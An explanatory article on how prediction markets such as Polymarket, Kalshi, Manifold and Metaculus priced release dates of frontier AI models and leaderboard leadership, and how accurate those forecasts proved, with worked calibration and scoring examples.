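# Prediction market forecasts of frontier AI model release dates and their accuracy

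## How release-date markets work, with GPT-5 as the example

Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as a candidate winning an election or a company launching a product. Since 2023 traders have used them to bet on frontier AI models, the most capable systems from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some contracts depend on when the next model comes out, and others on which company tops a public ranking of models on a given day. A contract's price can be read as a probability, and newspapers have started to print these prices as forecasts. Dow Jones announced in January 2026 that it would display odds from the prediction market Polymarket in its publications, according to *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a study of how well Polymarket prices anticipate events and their dates.

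GPT-5 is OpenAI's successor to GPT-4. People were already forecasting its release date the day after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and they continued until OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025.

### Platforms, contracts and rules

Most of these forecasts come from four platforms. Polymarket and the US exchange Kalshi take real money. Polymarket settles trades on a blockchain. Fan and colleagues count more than 3.1 million accounts there between November 2022 and September 2026, trading contracts with a face value of about $110 billion. Manifold runs mainly on play money called mana, though for a time it also had sweepstakes markets with cash prizes. Metaculus has no trading. Its users submit probabilities, or distributions over possible dates, and earn scores for accuracy. The site combines their answers into a community prediction, which is a time-weighted median.

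On Polymarket, a trader can always exchange one dollar (in practice one USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar) for a Yes share and a No share in the same question. When the question resolves, the winning share pays one dollar and the other pays nothing. A trader who buys Yes at 24 cents breaks even on average if the event has a 24% chance, so 24% is the implied probability. This calculation leaves out traders' attitudes to risk and the interest they give up while holding shares.

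A release-date contract pays out according to its resolution rule, the written text that defines which outcome wins. Struct, a site that lists Polymarket trades, reproduces the rule for GPT-5. OpenAI had to make the model available to the general public by 11:59 pm Eastern Time on the deadline. An open beta or open rolling waitlist counted, but a closed beta or other private access did not. The model also had to be named GPT-5, or a variant such as "ChatGPT-5o", or be a successor to GPT-4 in the way that GPT-4 was to GPT-3. The rule explicitly excluded GPT-4.5. If traders dispute the reported outcome of a Polymarket contract, holders of a separate token called UMA vote on it.

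Rules for what looks like the same event can differ considerably. On Manifold, the user who creates a question writes and interprets its rule. Under the rule for Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?*, if access was rationed, the model would count as released only if most existing premium subscribers could use it in at least four of the listed countries. The creator of Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025) had to clarify three weeks before the deadline that an announcement alone would not be enough. Metaculus had separate questions about the announcement and public availability. A forecast such as "75% for GPT-5 in August" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the platform, the date of the forecast and the question's wording.

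### Reading a deadline ladder

The price of a contract with one deadline combines the chance that an event will happen at all with its likely timing. Platforms often list the same question under several deadlines, in a set called a deadline ladder. A launch by 31 July is also a launch by 31 December, so the December contract should never be cheaper than the July one. The difference between two neighboring prices is the implied probability that the launch falls between their deadlines.

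Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?* was a ladder of this kind. It required a broad, official release, free or at a reasonable price, and excluded test versions and previews. The prices below are from 12 July 2025, when OpenAI had not yet given a date. For comparison, the last column spreads the same 92% chance of a release in 2025 over the rest of the year at a constant daily rate.

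| Launch period | Price for a launch by the end of the period | Probability for the period | Constant-rate reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–31 July | 24% | 24% | 25% |
| August | 75% | 51% | 27% |
| September | 85% | 10% | 17% |
| October | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| November | 89% | 2% | 7% |
| December | 92% | 3% | 5% |
| 2026 or later, or never | – | 8% | 8% |

The third column is the implied release-date distribution. Its median, the date by which a launch is as likely as not, falls in August, but finding the day requires an assumption about how the chance of a launch varies within the month. Fan and colleagues assume that an event that has not yet happened has the same chance of happening on each day between two deadlines. The chance that GPT-5 has not launched is 76% on 1 August and 25% at the end of the month, which implies a daily chance of launch of about 3.5%, since 76% × 0.965^31 is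 about 25%. The chance of no launch drops below 50% on the twelfth day, so the median is 12 August. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, five days earlier.

The prices are not precise to the percentage point. A day after that snapshot, the separate Manifold market on nearly the same event, a launch by 31 July, stood at 19%, compared with 24% on the ladder.

Two ways to grade such forecasts are calibration and the Brier score. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Measuring this takes many forecasts, so a single launch is not enough. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Because GPT-5 launched before September, the July ladder's 75% forecast of that scores (1 − 0.75)² =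 0.0625, while a 50% forecast would score 0.25.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened, and scores closer to zero are better. Like the Brier score, it is "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a fair die. A forecast of 17% for rolling a six averages −0.45, compared with −0.54 for a forecast of 5% and −0.51 for 30%.

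With base-2 logarithms, scores are in bits, and doubling the probability on the true outcome adds one bit. The Manifold traders put 51% on August, which scores −0.97 bits. The constant-rate reference puts 27% on August and scores −1.88. The traders' gain of about 0.9 bits comes entirely from timing, because the reference starts from the same 92%. This is well above the average gain of 0.11 bits that Fan and colleagues found in ladders on geopolitical events that did happen, but it comes from one ladder on one day, 26 days before the launch.

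### The forecasts from March 2023 to the launch

Earlier forecasts were much less accurate. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) opened on 15 March 2023 and eventually drew 1,229 forecasters. In late 2023, its median forecast was September 2024, about eleven months too early. At the time, Manifold traders gave a 62% chance of a release before 2025, and a new real-money contract on Kalshi had similar odds.

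These forecasters expected OpenAI to work a good deal faster than it had before. GPT-4 had come 34 months after GPT-3. Anyone who simply assumed the same gap again would have said late December 2025, and would have missed by less than five months. (The rule looks good partly in hindsight. The gaps between GPT models had grown from 8 months to 15 to 34, and someone who extrapolated the growth would have landed around the start of 2029.)

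Metaculus (2023) also had a version of the question that was conditional on the answer to another question, about legislation limiting large language models. When it closed on 1 January 2024, its median was 22 January 2025, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 15 June 2024 to 30 August 2025. The median was too early, but the forecasters were rightly quite unsure, and the true date fell just inside that range.

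People with better access to OpenAI were no better at predicting the release date. In March 2024 Business Insider, citing two people familiar with the company, reported that GPT-5 was on track for the middle of the year, probably the summer. Manifold's market *Will OpenAI release GPT-5 this summer (2024) as BusinessInsider claims?* (2024) resolved No on 1 September.

By 20 September 2024, traders on the main Manifold ladder had moved their expectations to the following winter. They put the chance of a release at 23% before January 2025, 43% before February and 62% before March. The same interpolation as before gives a median of about 10 February, nearly six months before the actual release. Prices then fell fairly quickly, and by 29 November a release before March was at 28% and one before January was at 11%.

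Naming may explain part of the September forecast's error, though it is hard to say how much. In February 2025 OpenAI released a large new model, codenamed Orion, as GPT-4.5, and some traders may have been expecting that model under the name GPT-5. Under the ladder's rule, a model with another name counted only if OpenAI made clear that it was the one everybody had been expecting as GPT-5, so the February launch did not trigger a payout. Release-date markets always depend partly on what the company chooses to call its models.

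Three early Polymarket contracts on GPT-5 resolved No. The first, on an announcement in the last quarter of 2024, had a trading volume of $571,900, according to Orrery's *GPT-5 announced in Q4 2024?*, an archive page for the closed contract. Its rule was easier to satisfy than the later ones because an official OpenAI statement that the model was complete would have been enough, though an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would not. The second, on a release by 31 May 2025, had a volume of only $27,900, according to Orrery's *Will GPT-5 be released by May 31?*. For the third, on a release by 30 June, Struct shows $435,000 from 673 traders.

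Manifold prices from that spring give an idea of what people expected for those two deadlines. On 13 April 2025, a thinly traded Manifold ladder put the chance of a release at 10% before June, 31% before July, 46% before August and 70% before September. The median was about 5 August, two days off the actual release date, which was almost four months away. Two days earlier, another Manifold market, *When will GPT 5 be released?*, which asked for the exact month, had May at 29%, June at 19%, July at 15% and August at just 10%, compared with 24% for August on the ladder. Singling out the ladder's median as evidence of foresight therefore relies on already knowing the release date.

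Metaculus forecasters were closer by then too. In a copy of the announcement question from some time between December 2024 and March 2025, 996 forecasters had a median date of 5 July 2025, with the middle half of the distribution between 1 May and 30 September. The median was about a month early, and the true date was well inside that range. This is probably the most respectable of the GPT-5 forecasts made several months ahead, because so many people contributed to it.

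### What the final forecasts are worth

The final forecasts look very accurate. The announcement question ended with a median of 14 August 2025, a week after the event. Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), with 113 forecasters, ended on 12 August. The availability date should have been the later one, since a company can hardly release a model to the public before announcing it, but different groups of people answered the two questions. The final announcement forecast also had a quarter of its probability before 30 July, on dates that had already passed, presumably because many users had not updated their old forecasts.

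Metaculus also publishes a baseline score, which compares the probability density a forecast put on the true date with that of a flat forecast, which treats every date in the question's range alike. The formula in the Metaculus FAQ is 100 × (ln density − ln flat density) / 2, so a flat forecast scores 0. Metaculus averages the score over every moment from the question's opening to its scheduled close. The community prediction scored 7.0 on the announcement question and 11.6 on the availability question. The average on continuous questions like these was +13 as of November 2023.

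Part of the shortfall is an artifact of how Metaculus scores questions that resolve early, because it counts the remaining days as zero. The announcement question resolved after 876 of its 1,156 scheduled days, so the community prediction's score averaged about 9.2 while the question was live. The same correction gives about 15 for the availability question. A score of 9.2 corresponds to putting 1.2 times as much probability density on the true date as a flat forecast would, and a score of 15 corresponds to about 1.35 times as much. On average, the announcement forecast was only slightly more informative than a flat forecast over nearly two and a half years.

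Part of even that 7.0 average came from the last weeks. The final distribution put a quarter of its probability in the fifteen days from 30 July to 14 August. If the question's range began on its opening day, this is roughly twenty times the density of a flat distribution, which gives a score of about +150. Each week at that level adds 0.9 points to the lifetime score, so a few such weeks would account for a good part of the total. The community prediction must have scored close to zero for much of 2023 and 2024, and quite possibly below zero at times.

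By launch week the release was easy to predict, because Altman had talked about it on Theo Von's podcast and posted about it on X, and details had leaked to the press. *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* (Digital Money Box, 2025) reported that Polymarket traders put the chance of a release by Sunday 10 August at 75%, and mentioned speculation that some of the buyers were insiders. The July ladder implied a daily chance of 3.5%. If that rate had still applied on the morning of Monday 4 August, the chance of a launch in the seven days to 10 August would have been only 22%. The comparison is rough and uses two different platforms, but most of the rise from 22% to 75% must reflect information that arrived after 12 July.

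Closing prices are even less useful for judging accuracy. In the last trades Struct lists for the 10 August contract, which drew $3 million from 1,481 traders, Yes cost 99.8 to 99.9 cents. In the last trades on the 30 June contract, No cost 99.6 to 99.9 cents. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) ended at 99.9% and resolved Yes. A tally of final forecasts would count all three as correct, but it would also count a market as correct if its traders had been wrong for two years and changed their prices only after reading the announcement.

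A fairer test compares how long traders expected to wait with how long they actually waited. On 20 September 2024, the median forecast on the main Manifold ladder was 143 days away, but GPT-5 launched 321 days after that date. On 12 July 2025, the median was 31 days away, and GPT-5 launched after 26. Missing by only five days is easy when the whole wait is less than a month.

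## Other model launches and the evidence on calibration

Forecasts of GPT-5's release span more than two years. For most other models, only one or two prices survive, in a copied market page or a news report. The table covers models launched between April and September 2026 for which dated odds are available. "Too late" means that traders gave the company less than a 50% chance of meeting a deadline that it then met.

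| Model and question | Platform | Date of odds (2026) | Odds | Actual launch (2026) | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 by 31 May | Polymarket | about 10 April | 38% | 16 April | Too late |
| GPT-5.5 by 30 April | Polymarket | about 22 April | 98% | 23 April | None |
| Claude 5 by 30 June | Polymarket | 25 April | 17% | 9 June, as Claude Fable 5 | Too late, if Fable 5 counts |
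| Claude Mythos by 30 June | Polymarket | 14 May | 11% | 9 June, as Claude Fable 5 | Too late |
| Claude Mythos before 1 August | Kalshi | just before the 9 June launch | 89% | No public model of that name by the deadline | Too early |
| GPT-6 by 30 September | Polymarket | 25 April | 57% | 3 September, to selected organizations first | None |
| GPT-6 by 30 September | Polymarket | about 14 August | 43% | As above | Too late |
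| OpenAI's Astra by 15 September | Polymarket | 14 August | 40% | 3 September, as GPT-6 Astra, to selected organizations first | Too late |
| OpenAI's Astra by 15 September | Polymarket | 19 August at the latest | 59% | As above | None |

### The last days before a launch

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. About a week earlier, Polymarket traders put the chance of a release by 31 May at 38%, according to Miller's short market report *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 Release* (2026). If the chance of release was the same each day, that implies about a 5% chance of release by 16 April. By 15 April, a contract on a launch the next day was trading at 46%, as Miller reported in *Anthropic Confirms Claude Opus 4.7 Release, Boosts Prediction Market Confidence* (2026). Traders must have learned most of what they knew about the date within that week.

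OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week later, on 23 April. The contract for a launch by 30 April rose from 98% to 100% within a day, according to Miller's *Market Insights on the Launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5* (2026). Miller's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5* (2026) reports a price of about 95% for the 30 June contract before the launch. A contract with a later deadline should cost at least as much, so the two prices probably come from different days. Like the closing prices for GPT-5, they give little information about how far in advance traders expected the launch.

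### Claude Mythos, released as Claude Fable

On 26 March 2026, a data leak exposed an unreleased Anthropic model called Claude Mythos, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with early users. Polymarket listed contracts on the model's public release. The contract for release by 30 June stood at 21% on 2 May, according to a copy of the market page on Papermarket (*Claude Mythos released by…?*), and had fallen to 11% by 14 May, according to a later copy of Polymarket's page of the same title. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June.

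The weekend before the launch, people watching Anthropic's systems spotted the name "claude-fable-5". On 9 June, The Information reported that a Mythos-class model called Claude Fable would come out later that day. A bot on Manifold cited both the name and the report when it bought Yes at 96% in a market on Claude Fable, according to a copy of the page on Mantic.

Anthropic launched two versions on 9 June: Claude Mythos 5, only for vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, with additional safeguards, for the general public. Polymarket's rule covered either a model named Claude Mythos or one confirmed to be the model in the leak. The contract for a release by 9 June went to 100%, with $1.2 million in volume, according to Struct.

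Kalshi's contract required Anthropic to release "a model called Mythos" to the public, according to the wording that Stokastic's *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (2026) copied from the exchange. Octagon AI (2026) reported that the price for a release before 1 August fell by 82 points to 7% on the day of the launch, so it must have been about 89% before. A forecast of 89% for something that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.79, close to the worst possible score of 1. Traders who bought Yes because they expected Anthropic to make its new model public that summer were right about the release, but they lost money because the model had a different name.

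At the start of September, Kalshi's contract was still open, and the year-end deadline traded at 25 cents. By then Kalshi also had a contract on Anthropic's next model in the "Mythos tier". Its rule accepted both brand names, and it paid out when Anthropic released Fable 5.1.

A release also doesn't guarantee lasting access. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after launching it, in response to a US government directive. Polymarket then opened a contract on whether access would be restored. The rule for it in Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* describes the model as "also known as" Claude Mythos.

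A further Polymarket contract asked about "Claude 5", with the same kind of naming rule as the GPT-5 contracts, according to Struct. Whether Claude Fable 5 counts as the successor to Claude 4 is a matter of interpretation, though the number helps. On 25 April the price for a release by 30 June was 17%, and it had fallen by 23.5 points in a week, according to Orrery's *Will Claude 5 be released by June 30, 2026?*

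Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?* (2026) shows that the GPT-6 contract for 30 September fell 20.5 points to 57% in the same week. Anthropic had just released Opus 4.7, and OpenAI had just released GPT-5.5. Traders may have reasoned that a company that has just shipped an intermediate model will take longer to release its next major one, but both companies released theirs before the deadline. The price changes may not mean much, because the GPT-6 contract lost 14.5 of its 20.5 points on a single day when people traded $141 worth of shares.

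### GPT-6 and the safety delay

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed an internal model called Astra, which it described as its next major model. The same day, Polymarket opened a deadline ladder on Astra's release. It already had one on GPT-6. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had slowed the release because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI applies that label to models that can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

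The two ladders looked like this a week later. The Astra prices are from a copy of Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) stored on 14 August. All but one of the GPT-6 prices are from Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?*, which is undated but seems to be from about the same day. The exception is the 15 September price, which is from Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?* and is dated 15 August.

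| Deadline | Astra, under any name | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August | 13% | 11% |
| 15 September | 40% | 21% |
| 30 September | 78% | 43% |
| 31 October | 89% | – |
| 31 December | – | 84% |

Naming is the obvious explanation for the gap, but it doesn't fit well with the year-end price. The Astra contracts paid out whatever OpenAI called the model, while the GPT-6 contracts required a model to be named GPT-6 or generally recognized as the successor to GPT-5. If no other model could qualify as GPT-6, the September prices imply that traders saw only a 55% chance (43/78) that an Astra released by then would count. Yet they put the chance of GPT-6 by the end of the year at 84%. They would have had to expect Astra under another name in September and a separate GPT-6 by December, which is possible but seems unlikely.

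Thin trading could explain the gap at least as well. Only $10.64 had ever been traded on the 15 September GPT-6 contract, and the best offers to buy and sell were 20 cents apart. The 30 September contract was busier, with $7,800 traded in a day, but its price fell by 13.5 points that day, so a few hours' difference between the snapshots could account for part of the gap.

The delay itself sharply lowered the price of the GPT-6 contract. The price for a release by 30 September had been as high as 78% in July, according to 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), a Taiwanese news item based on a Yahoo Finance report. By mid-August it had fallen to 43%. The article calls the decline slight, but it compares the July price for GPT-6 with the August price of a different contract, Astra, which was at 72%.

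That article, from 19 August, also gave Astra a 59% chance of release by 15 September. Within about five days, traders became more confident of a release in the first half of September and slightly less confident of one by the end of the month. With the interpolation used for GPT-5, the median release date moved from 18 September to about 9 September. Myriad, a smaller prediction market, gave a 39% chance of release in the week from 31 August to 6 September.

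OpenAI launched the model on 3 September, and its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, settled the name. A limited set of organizations in the Daybreak Access program got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes OpenAI's announcement to the same effect. Polymarket's rule excluded private access, so its contracts depended on the date of the wider release. The mid-August median was about two weeks later than the first launch and somewhat closer to the wider one. Traders had overestimated how long the extra safety testing would take, although they had no good way of knowing.

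### Why a handful of launches can't establish calibration

In most rows of the table, traders were either right or expected the model too late, whereas they had mostly expected GPT-5 too early. The table can't show whether they had overcorrected, because nearly all its contracts are on launches that met their deadlines, and a price on such a contract can only be too low. Prices could be too high only on contracts for models that missed their deadlines, and the only one in the table is the Kalshi contract whose outcome depended on a name.

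There are also far too few launches to measure calibration. If perfectly calibrated traders priced five separate launches at 70%, all five would happen about one time in six (0.7^5 ≈ 17%). It would take about 320 separate launches priced near 70% to estimate, to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, how often such launches happen.

Additional deadlines for the same launch add little evidence about calibration. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it settled every open Polymarket deadline for Mythos at once. Fan and colleagues describe a more extreme case, the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026. One week before, Polymarket had 25 open contracts on whether a strike would happen by various dates. The strike resolved 18 of them to Yes, and 8 of these had prices above 50%. Counting the 18 as independent forecasts would greatly overstate the evidence, because they all depended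 on one decision.

### Larger samples

Larger studies have enough events to measure calibration, but none of those discussed here isolates AI launches. Fan and colleagues found the first public report of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as strikes, ceasefires and meetings, and checked the price of the most heavily traded Polymarket contract on each. One day before the report, 109 of the 193 contracts then trading were priced at 50% or more, a recall of 56%. Seven days before, recall was 43%. For 51 scheduled central bank interest-rate decisions, recall was 100% a day ahead and 98% a week ahead.

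Polymarket advertises an accuracy of 90.4% one month before resolution, counting a price as correct if it is on the right side of 50%. But 74% of Polymarket's Yes/No markets resolve No, so a trader who always bet on No would be right 74% of the time.

A day ahead, the median price was 97% for talks, meetings and calls but only 32% for military strikes and for ceasefires. It's hard to say which figure is the better guide to model launches, which have something in common with both groups. Many people prepare a launch and some of them talk to the press, as with a diplomatic meeting, but the company can keep the date secret or change it at the last minute.

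Fan and colleagues also separated the market's forecast of whether an event will happen from its forecast of when. The price for the last deadline on a ladder gives the probability that the event happens by that date. Dividing the probability of each period by that price gives the forecast of when the event will happen if it happens by the last deadline. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the log score splits exactly into a score for each forecast.

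For example, on 14 August traders in the Astra ladder put 89% on a release by 31 October and 27% on a release from 1 to 15 September. Given a release by 31 October, the implied chance that it would come in that September period was therefore 30%. If the wider release did come then, as OpenAI's wording suggests, the log score was −1.89 bits, with −0.17 from the forecast of whether the release would happen by 31 October and −1.72 from the forecast of when. A constant daily rate with the same 89% total would have put 21% on the September period, so the traders' timing scored about 0.3 bits better, even though their median date was late.

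In the geopolitical sample, the average gain from timing was much smaller. Fan and colleagues scored 282 of their 338 ladders on every day with enough recent trading, for a total of 12,573 daily forecasts. Prices carried 0.25 bits of information about whether the event would happen, compared with the base rate for ladders with a similar time left. They carried 0.04 bits about when it would happen, compared with assuming a constant daily rate. Timing made up 13% of the information. But the ladders belong to only 45 separate storylines, and the confidence interval for the timing gain includes zero.

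Nearly all the timing information came from days when the implied probability of the event was already 50% or more. When it was below 20%, the market's dates were less accurate than the constant rate's. Even one day before an event, the first deadline priced at 50% or more was typically 18 days too late. The GPT-5 ladder of July 2025 fits this pattern, since it did well on timing and priced a release that year at 92%. Traders probably can't predict the date of a launch they still consider unlikely.

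Reading the whole ladder did make short-term warnings more reliable. When the full ladder implied at least a 50% chance of an event within seven days, the event followed 44.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for the nearest single contract with a deadline at least a week away. But the ladder's warnings preceded only 18.8% of the events, compared with 43.5% for the single contract.

Fan and colleagues estimate that 1.4% to 3.8% of the accounts that made timing bets on at least five ladders had real skill at timing. But adding the skilled accounts' recent purchases to current prices did not improve predictions of whether an event would happen within the next three days.

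In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) used a larger and broader sample of 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. Le measured calibration by fitting the equation logit(frequency) = a + b × logit(price), where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If a is 0 and b is 1, prices match how often events happen. Prices are too extreme if b is below 1 and too close to 50% if b is above 1, which means likely events are underpriced and unlikely ones overpriced when b is above 1.

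On Kalshi, political prices were too close to 50% at almost every time horizon. Between two days and a week before a contract closed, their b was 1.83, which implies that contracts priced at 70% resolved yes about 83% of the time (taking a as 0). In the last two days, sports prices were close to calibrated, with b between 0.90 and 1.10, while weather prices were too extreme, with b between 0.69 and 0.97. More than a month before closing, b averaged 1.32 across all categories and trade sizes. Le estimates that roughly half of the variation between the raw slopes is statistical noise.

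Le's comparison leaves out Polymarket's "Other" category, which includes technology launches, so it doesn't show how well launch prices are calibrated. The contract for Astra by 30 September was at 78% with 47 days to go. At that distance, the calibration slope b was 0.96 for entertainment on Kalshi and 1.74 for sports. A price of 78% would therefore imply a probability of 77% if launches behave like entertainment and 90% if they behave like sports.

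The closest sample to AI launches is from Manifold. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a post with code published under the name Expertium, compares market prices with outcomes. It covers all resolved Yes/No markets on the site, which an AI model collected for the author, except those that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders. Three days after a market opened, the average price was about 8 percentage points higher than the share of markets that resolved Yes. The difference was about 6 points halfway through and 1 point three days before resolution.

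The post also gives a skill score for each topic, where 0 means no better than always predicting the topic's base rate and 1 means perfect. The 4,215 markets tagged "AI" scored 0.17 early on, 0.31 halfway and 0.64 near the end. The 1,314 tagged "OpenAI" did slightly better, at 0.23, 0.40 and 0.68. Both tags include many questions besides release dates. Across all topics, early prices on markets that lasted about a year were hardly better than the base rate. The GPT-5 forecasts did similarly in 2023 and 2024.

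The 8-point bias probably shouldn't be applied to AI launches. The author thinks a good part of it comes from one tag, for New Year's resolutions in 2024, where only 16% of 6,082 markets resolved Yes. A commenter pointed out the more basic problem that the filters depend on how long a market lasted and how many traders it eventually had, which nobody knows when the forecast is made. The author agreed and planned to withdraw the post while looking for a fix. The last two snapshots have the same problem, because a market on a model release often resolves when the model comes out, and a trader looking at the price doesn't know that the launch is three days away.

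## Bets on which company leads the model leaderboard

A release-date contract pays out no matter how good the new model is. Polymarket also has monthly contracts on which company will have the "best AI model" at the end of the month. These settle according to the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models by users' votes, formerly called Chatbot Arena or LMArena.

The rule for August 2025 is typical. According to Accrue's copy of the contract's listing, *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, the winner would be the company whose model had the highest score on the text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 August, with the style control setting off. If two models tied, the company whose name came first alphabetically would win, so Google would beat xAI. If the site was down at noon, the winner would be decided by the first check after it came back.

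### How votes become a score

Arena shows users two answers to their prompt side by side, without the models' names, and they vote for the one they prefer, as Contrary Research describes. Arena then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. This is a standard way to rate competitors from the results of matches between pairs. Leaving aside tied votes, it assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

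P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model that leads its rival by 100 points should win 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 10 points should win 51.4%.

Voters tend to prefer long answers with many headings, lists and bold type. Style control adds terms for these features to the scoring formula, estimates how much each one affects votes, and removes that effect from the scores. The adjustment doesn't separate padding from useful detail, so a model whose answers are longer because they are more thorough may also lose points.

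By October 2025, Arena showed scores with style control on by default. That month, according to Struct's listings, Polymarket ran two contracts that settled on the same table at the same hour, one with style control on and one with it off. They could easily have resolved in favor of different companies. Suppose Google's model leads OpenAI's by 1,470 to 1,460 without style control, but 15 points of Google's score come from longer and more heavily formatted answers. With style control on, the same votes give OpenAI's model a lead of 1,460 to 1,455. A trader who bought Google in both contracts would win one bet and lose the other.

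Polymarket also offered a December 2025 contract that used adjusted rankings, which Accrue lists as *Which company has top AI model end of December? (Style Control On)*. The November 2025 and January 2026 contracts that Struct lists had style control off. Another contract on Struct paid out if a company reached or tied for first place at any time before the end of 2025, even if it never led at the end of a month.

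Polymarket's later market *Best AI model on August 31?* (2026) pays on a particular model and is decided first by the table's rank column. Models whose scores are too close to separate statistically can share a rank, so ties matter more than under a rule based on scores. Kalshi's monthly contracts also pay on a named model, and Kalshi checks the table at 10 am, two hours before Polymarket, according to PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026).

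### The August 2025 reversal

The August 2025 contract covered twelve companies and had a volume of $7.5 million. Google's price rose from about 25% to about 80% when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, according to a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Google's Genie is more impressive than GPT5* who read the figures off the price graph.

Google's 25% left roughly 75% for the other eleven companies, and OpenAI probably had nearly all of it. According to Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?*, one trader made about $100,000 betting against OpenAI, apparently after paying an average of 26.8 cents per No share. That corresponds to a price of about 73% for OpenAI. After the launch, OpenAI can't have been much above 20%.

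The prices moved because GPT-5 appeared on the leaderboard with 1,462 points, behind Google's existing model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had 1,471. Google hadn't released anything new that day. The article under discussion had interpreted the graph as showing that traders expected Google to announce Gemini 3 in August, but readers pointed out that Google only had to keep its lead.

A nine-point lead means voters would prefer Gemini over GPT-5 51.3% of the time, so 80% was a reasonable price. A score based on 2,000 votes against similarly rated models has a margin of error of about 15 points either way at 95% confidence. More votes or an updated version from OpenAI could have put GPT-5 ahead, but neither did, and the contract paid out on Google. A 25% forecast for Google has a Brier score of 0.56, compared with 0.04 for an 80% forecast.

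### Launch, listing and votes

A company that doesn't lead the table can win one of these contracts only if it launches a better model in time, Arena lists the model before the deadline, and voters rate it first. The chance of winning is the product of these three probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. In August 2025, traders were right about the launch of GPT-5, and Arena had listed it by the next day, but traders misjudged how voters would rate it.

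On 24 March 2026, PredictMarketCap recorded an 89% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5.5 by 30 June and a 28% chance that OpenAI would lead the leaderboard on that date. If OpenAI could only win with GPT-5.5, traders saw roughly a 31% chance (28/89) that a GPT-5.5 released in time would also be listed and come first in the voting. This is probably a little high, because the June prices for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI added up to 116%, and only one company can win. Scaling those prices down to total 100% lowers the estimate to 27%.

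OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, but on 14 June traders gave Anthropic a 90% chance of leading the leaderboard at the end of the month, according to Struct.

A model can be listed quickly if its company tested it on Arena before launch. Under the policy Arena described in 2025, a model tested this way could join the leaderboard once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. An untested model has to collect its votes after release, so one released on the 30th may not be listed in time for a bet that settles at the end of the month. Arena publishes scores only for publicly available models.

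Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, shows why availability matters. Polymarket had separate contracts on the next Mythos model's debut score on the leaderboard. By 11 June 2026, two days after Fable 5 launched, traders were practically certain that the score would be at least 1,530 and less than 1,540, according to a copy of Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 15 or later?* that also lists other contracts. Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June. The contract for the best model on 13 June went to a version of the older Claude Opus 4.6, quite possibly because the suspension meant Fable 5 could no longer win. This made little difference to the company contract, since Anthropic owned both models.

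Contracts on individual models can depend on even smaller distinctions. On 23 August 2026, the two favorites for the end of that month were "claude-opus-5-high" at 53% and "claude-opus-5-max" at 45%. Traders were almost sure that Anthropic would win but had little idea which version of Claude Opus 5 voters would prefer.

### How the favorites have changed

The table shows odds for several other months. Mousterou (2025) posted the January 2025 prices on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Kubinec's December 2025 newsletter, *Prediction markets*, reported Google's odds for March and June 2026. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December 2026?* gives the July 2026 prices. The October 2026 prices come from a Taiwanese news item, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026). A dash means the source gives no price.

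| Leader at the end of | Date of odds | Platform | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3 January 2025 | Polymarket | 2% | 83% | 13% |
| March 2026 | 26 December 2025 | Polymarket | – | 74% | – |
| March 2026 | 24 March 2026 | Polymarket | 97% | 1% | 0.3% |
| June 2026 | 26 December 2025 | Polymarket | – | 65% | – |
| June 2026 | 24 March 2026 | Polymarket | 57% | 27% | 28% |
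| June 2026 | 13–14 June 2026 | Polymarket | 83–90% | – | – |
| October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | Polymarket | 23% | 70% | under 1% |
| December 2026 | 24 March 2026 | Kalshi | 48% | 26% | 14% |
| December 2026 | 29 July 2026 | Polymarket | – | 12% | 9% |

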